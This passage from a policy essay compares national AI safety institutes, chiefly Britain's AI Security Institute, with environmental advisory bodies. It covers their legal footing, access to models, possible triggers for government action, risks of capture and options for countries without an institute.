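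The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. A year later the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Most bills that reach this stage go no further. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site.

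The EU's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires the Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice. This is probably the closest any of these bodies comes to a legal duty to read the international reports.

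The entries below for Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India describe the institutes as their governments launched them in 2024 and early 2025.

| Body | Legal footing | Own powers over developers | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers created it, with no act of its own | None | More than 100 technical staff, £120 million extra |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department, with a bill in Congress | None | Bill would authorise funding |
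| EU AI Office | AI Act and a Commission decision | Information, testing, fines, through the Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Japan | Part of a government IT agency | None | Small staff |
| South Korea | Named in the national AI law | None | About 30 staff planned |
| Singapore | Research centre at a university | None | S$50 million for the host centre |
| Canada | Programme of the industry ministry | None | C$50 million over five years |
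| India | Network of universities under the national AI programme | None | Shares the programme's budget |

Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled. Its founders have yet to make most of the choices discussed below.

### The network

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Australia and Kenya joined without having an institute, so membership, like naming a focal point, is weak evidence that a country has a matching agency. The members run joint tests and compare methods, and in December 2025 they renamed the network to emphasize measurement and evaluation. Several institutes, including the one in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which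 has probably done as much as the meetings to bring their work together.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Britain and the United States were both founding members of the network, but membership evidently gave the British institute no right to test American companies' models. The ozone officers' regional networks are also informal, but they have the backing of a treaty that obliges every government to report its figures.

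### Where the environmental comparison is weak

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, whereas the British Antarctic Survey could measure ozone over Halley Bay without any company's permission. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the lack of a statutory right of access second on its list of gaps in British law. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Environmental agencies also depend on companies for some of their data, as negotiators did for figures on CFC production. But an AI company controls the source of the harm as well as much of the evidence about it, and none of the environmental cases shows how well an adviser can work under those conditions.

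AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than climate evidence. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court could still rely on the range for emission cuts that the IPCC published in 2007. In April 2026 a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By 1 December AISI had reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two models had broken into its most difficult network in every completed run. The annual international report came out in February, so an official who relied on it would have known about neither result.

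These tests also show that AISI produces evidence. The ozone units and the Climate Change Committee mostly receive other people's findings, and the main question about them is what they pass on. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. That makes it closer to NASA and the British Antarctic Survey than to a national ozone unit, and a government could reasonably want it to spend its time on testing and leave reading the international assessments to someone else.

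### A duty on government to respond

Neither AI report recommends policies, so a duty to respond would have to apply to the national institute's advice. Parliament could, for instance, require AISI to publish each year what the international reports and its own tests mean for Britain, and require ministers to answer each point.

The British climate duty produced many replies that avoided the question, which suggests modest expectations for a legal duty on AI ministers. It might well produce more replies like one the AI minister has already given. On 16 September 2026 the Business Committee's chair wrote to the minister about the government's approach to regulation, and Narayan (2026) answered within a week that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

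AISI has also had a much better response without any such duty. On 29 November its directors warned that AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, the prime minister quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, spoke of a dangerous tipping point and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also sent the committee his own letter (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). No reply to the Climate Change Committee has been nearly as fast.

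But Burnham wanted to hear the warning, or at least wanted others to hear it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and he was preparing to host the G20. A duty to respond matters for advice that a prime minister would rather ignore, and this episode can't show what happens to such advice. He responded with principles and talks, so the letter reached the second step of uptake, debate.

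The requirement to publish advice may be the more useful half of the British climate duty. The Prime Minister's Office published AISI's letter on the government website, but nothing obliged it to. If the law required the institute to publish its advice, with cuts only for security and trade secrets, opponents and journalists could press for a better answer when ministers gave a poor one. The drawback is that advisers write more cautiously and say less when they know everything will be published, so private briefings would have to continue. Any deadline for a reply would also have to be short, because a new generation of models could appear within the three months usually allowed for replies to the Climate Change Committee.

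### A trigger that turns a finding into a decision

AISI has no equivalent of the endangerment finding that obliged the EPA to write rules. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if AISI found a serious risk, it could only advise the developer to reduce it.

The EU's AI Act contains two such mechanisms. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train must notify the Commission. The law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, so the developer has extra duties to assess and limit that risk. This resembles the German climate law, under which a calculation obliges the government to act. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to, so the alert works more like advice than like a trigger.

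Writing a good trigger for government action on AI is hard. The first gap the Business Committee identified is that Britain has never defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so there is no threshold for a test result to cross. Training effort is easy to measure but only roughly indicates what a model can do. A threshold based on a test would be more relevant but would go out of date. If Parliament had legislated in spring 2026 that ministers must act once a model defeated AISI's hardest network, that threshold might have seemed years away, but models had defeated the network by December.

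A trigger also changes how people behave before it takes effect. Officials who dislike the consequence can delay the test or narrow the question, much as EPA put off its finding on greenhouse gases. As long as access is voluntary, a company has little reason to hand over a model if a bad result could lead to a ban. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly argues that AISI should never become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

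A trigger makes sense only with a legal right of access, and the law should probably require a body other than the institute to act on it. The institute would publish a result, and a minister or regulator would have a fixed number of days to restrict the model or give reasons for not doing so. This is weaker than the American law was in 2009, but it forces a decision while leaving the political choice with someone voters can remove. An administration that wanted to escape it could still reinterpret the statute, as EPA did in 2026.

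### Protection against abolition or a new mission

Burnham broke up the science and technology ministry in July 2026, within weeks of taking office, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. He could do this by announcement, which the Cabinet Office explained in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In February 2025 the previous prime minister's government had changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published a few weeks earlier, had covered bias. If AISI was the British reader of that report, ministers removed part of the report's subject from the institute's remit within weeks, without a vote in Parliament.

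The July move doesn't seem to have hurt the institute. It now belongs to the department that serves the prime minister, it has more money, and its warning reached him directly. Not having a statute may even have helped, since it makes the institute easier for a prime minister to move, but the next prime minister could use that same freedom to push it away.

A statute protects an institute's existence much better than its willingness to act. It makes abolition slow and public, which is useful, but New Zealand's climate commission and EPA both had statutes, and neither kept its full role.

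An ordinary public authority with fixed pay scales might find it harder to recruit technical specialists. AISI has brought them into government although it pays less than the companies do, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this among its main successes. Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany's new institute should be a GmbH, a private limited company, on grounds of pay and flexibility. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become an independent arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. This is roughly the form of the Climate Change Committee, and it looks like the best of these options. A short clause could require ministers to explain any change of remit to Parliament before it took effect, and otherwise leave the institute free to adapt as the technology changes.

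### Translators and authors

In every successful environmental case, someone turned a global finding into a national one, as the Climate Change Committee did for net zero. The work is somewhat different for AI, because a model that can break into a company's network in Manchester can do the same in Nairobi. Countries differ in the systems a model could break into, the languages it handles badly, and the laws that already apply. Somebody who knows the national hospital system or the electricity grid may therefore be more useful than another machine-learning engineer. Two or three such people could read each international report and write a note for the relevant ministries, which would cost very little compared with testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that overstretching the technical staff would endanger AISI's most critical asset, which is a good reason to place these people elsewhere in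 government.

National bodies that interpret international findings can also make mistakes with official backing, as happened in India's review of the Himalayan glaciers. If an institute disagrees with an international finding, it should state the disagreement and give its evidence, so that the report's authors can respond.

Governments can also send their own experts to help write the reports, but this did little to win over reluctant governments on ozone and climate. Britain's large role in the international AI report brings a different risk. If the same small group tests the models, helps write the report and then advises ministers on what it means, nobody involved is well placed to notice a shared mistake. In countries with only a few experts, each month a specialist spends on a chapter is a month away from the ministry. These countries may do better with one seat on the advisory panel,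 held by someone who returns to a job with access to ministers.

### Countries that cannot afford an institute

Most governments will never test the most advanced models themselves, and need only someone who can read the results and knows whom to call. Pakistan's ozone unit costs the Multilateral Fund a little under $200,000 a year. At that price, offices in 100 countries would cost about $20 million a year, so the UK's additional £120 million for AISI (about $161 million) would pay for all of them for eight years. AI specialists cost more than ozone officers, but even at three times the price, the same money would pay for all 100 offices for more than two and a half years.

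Defining the daily work of such an office is harder. An ozone unit has treaty limits to enforce at the border, but no treaty sets a national limit for AI, and a model used over the internet doesn't pass through customs. Without a defined task, the office could become just a paid focal point. It would need a short list of duties from the start, such as collecting incident reports, advising on government purchases and responding to the international reports each year. It would also need longer-term funding than the ozone units in Central Asia had.

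The other option is a shared regional body. The EU's AI Office already serves 27 countries, several of which could not have built an equivalent. But EU bodies can rely on binding law, while most regional organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America have little power over their members. A regional team there could read assessments, test AI systems and advise governments. Each ministry would still need at least one person whose job is to follow the team's work, so the two options work better together.

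### Whether institutes filter what they pass on

Many of the people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who helped to set the institute up, had led OpenAI's governance team. Leung is now vice-chair and also advises the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Taskforce's job includes helping AI contribute to growth. AISI's money also came in a package that the Treasury presented mainly as a way to help British AI companies grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). An institute that depends on the part of government that promotes an industry has a motive to phrase its warnings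 gently, even if nobody asks it to.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has raised a related worry about ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said it was a clear conflict of interest that ARIA's chair had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic and meant to keep both posts.

The security services are the other possible filter. Until some time in 2026, AISI's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. People with that background understand attacks on computer networks and can read classified evidence, but their organisations keep most of what they learn secret. An institute close to the security services will probably advise ministers more on hacking and weapons than on discrimination or jobs, and AISI's 2025 change of name suggests the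 same emphasis.

AISI's November letter is some evidence against the charge of capture, since a captured body would be unlikely to announce that the companies' safety methods may fail. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because one of those companies, Anthropic, wanted governments to hear much the same thing. Its chief executive had called on them in September to slow the pace of development. A published AISI finding that a developer disputed and that cost the developer money would be a better test. The ozone assessments dealt with the risk of capture by using many scientists from many countries. This is a good argument for keeping the international reports even where a national institute is strong, because outsiders can check the institute's advice against them.

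### Doing without an institute

Regulators, courts and legislatures could, in principle, use the international reports directly. The American government has already restricted AI models without relying on a licensing law for AI. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for two of its models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first use of export controls on a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). California's legislature acted on the advice of a temporary group. A regulator with the AI Office's powers can run its own tests, so there is much less need for a separate institute.

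Ritchie's argument leads to a similar conclusion. If the institute can neither compel a company nor act on what it finds, a regulator is missing, and more money for testing will not create one. The Business Committee proposes both new legal duties on developers and rules for known risks, and says that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

Courts look like the weakest replacement for an institute. Someone who sued a government over AI would need evidence comparable to the public forecast that helped Urgenda, and much of it would be on a company's servers. A judge could use the international reports as evidence of the general risk, as the Strasbourg court did with the IPCC's, but not as proof that a particular unreleased model was unsafe. A public body with a right to test the model could provide that proof if the law also let it publish the result.
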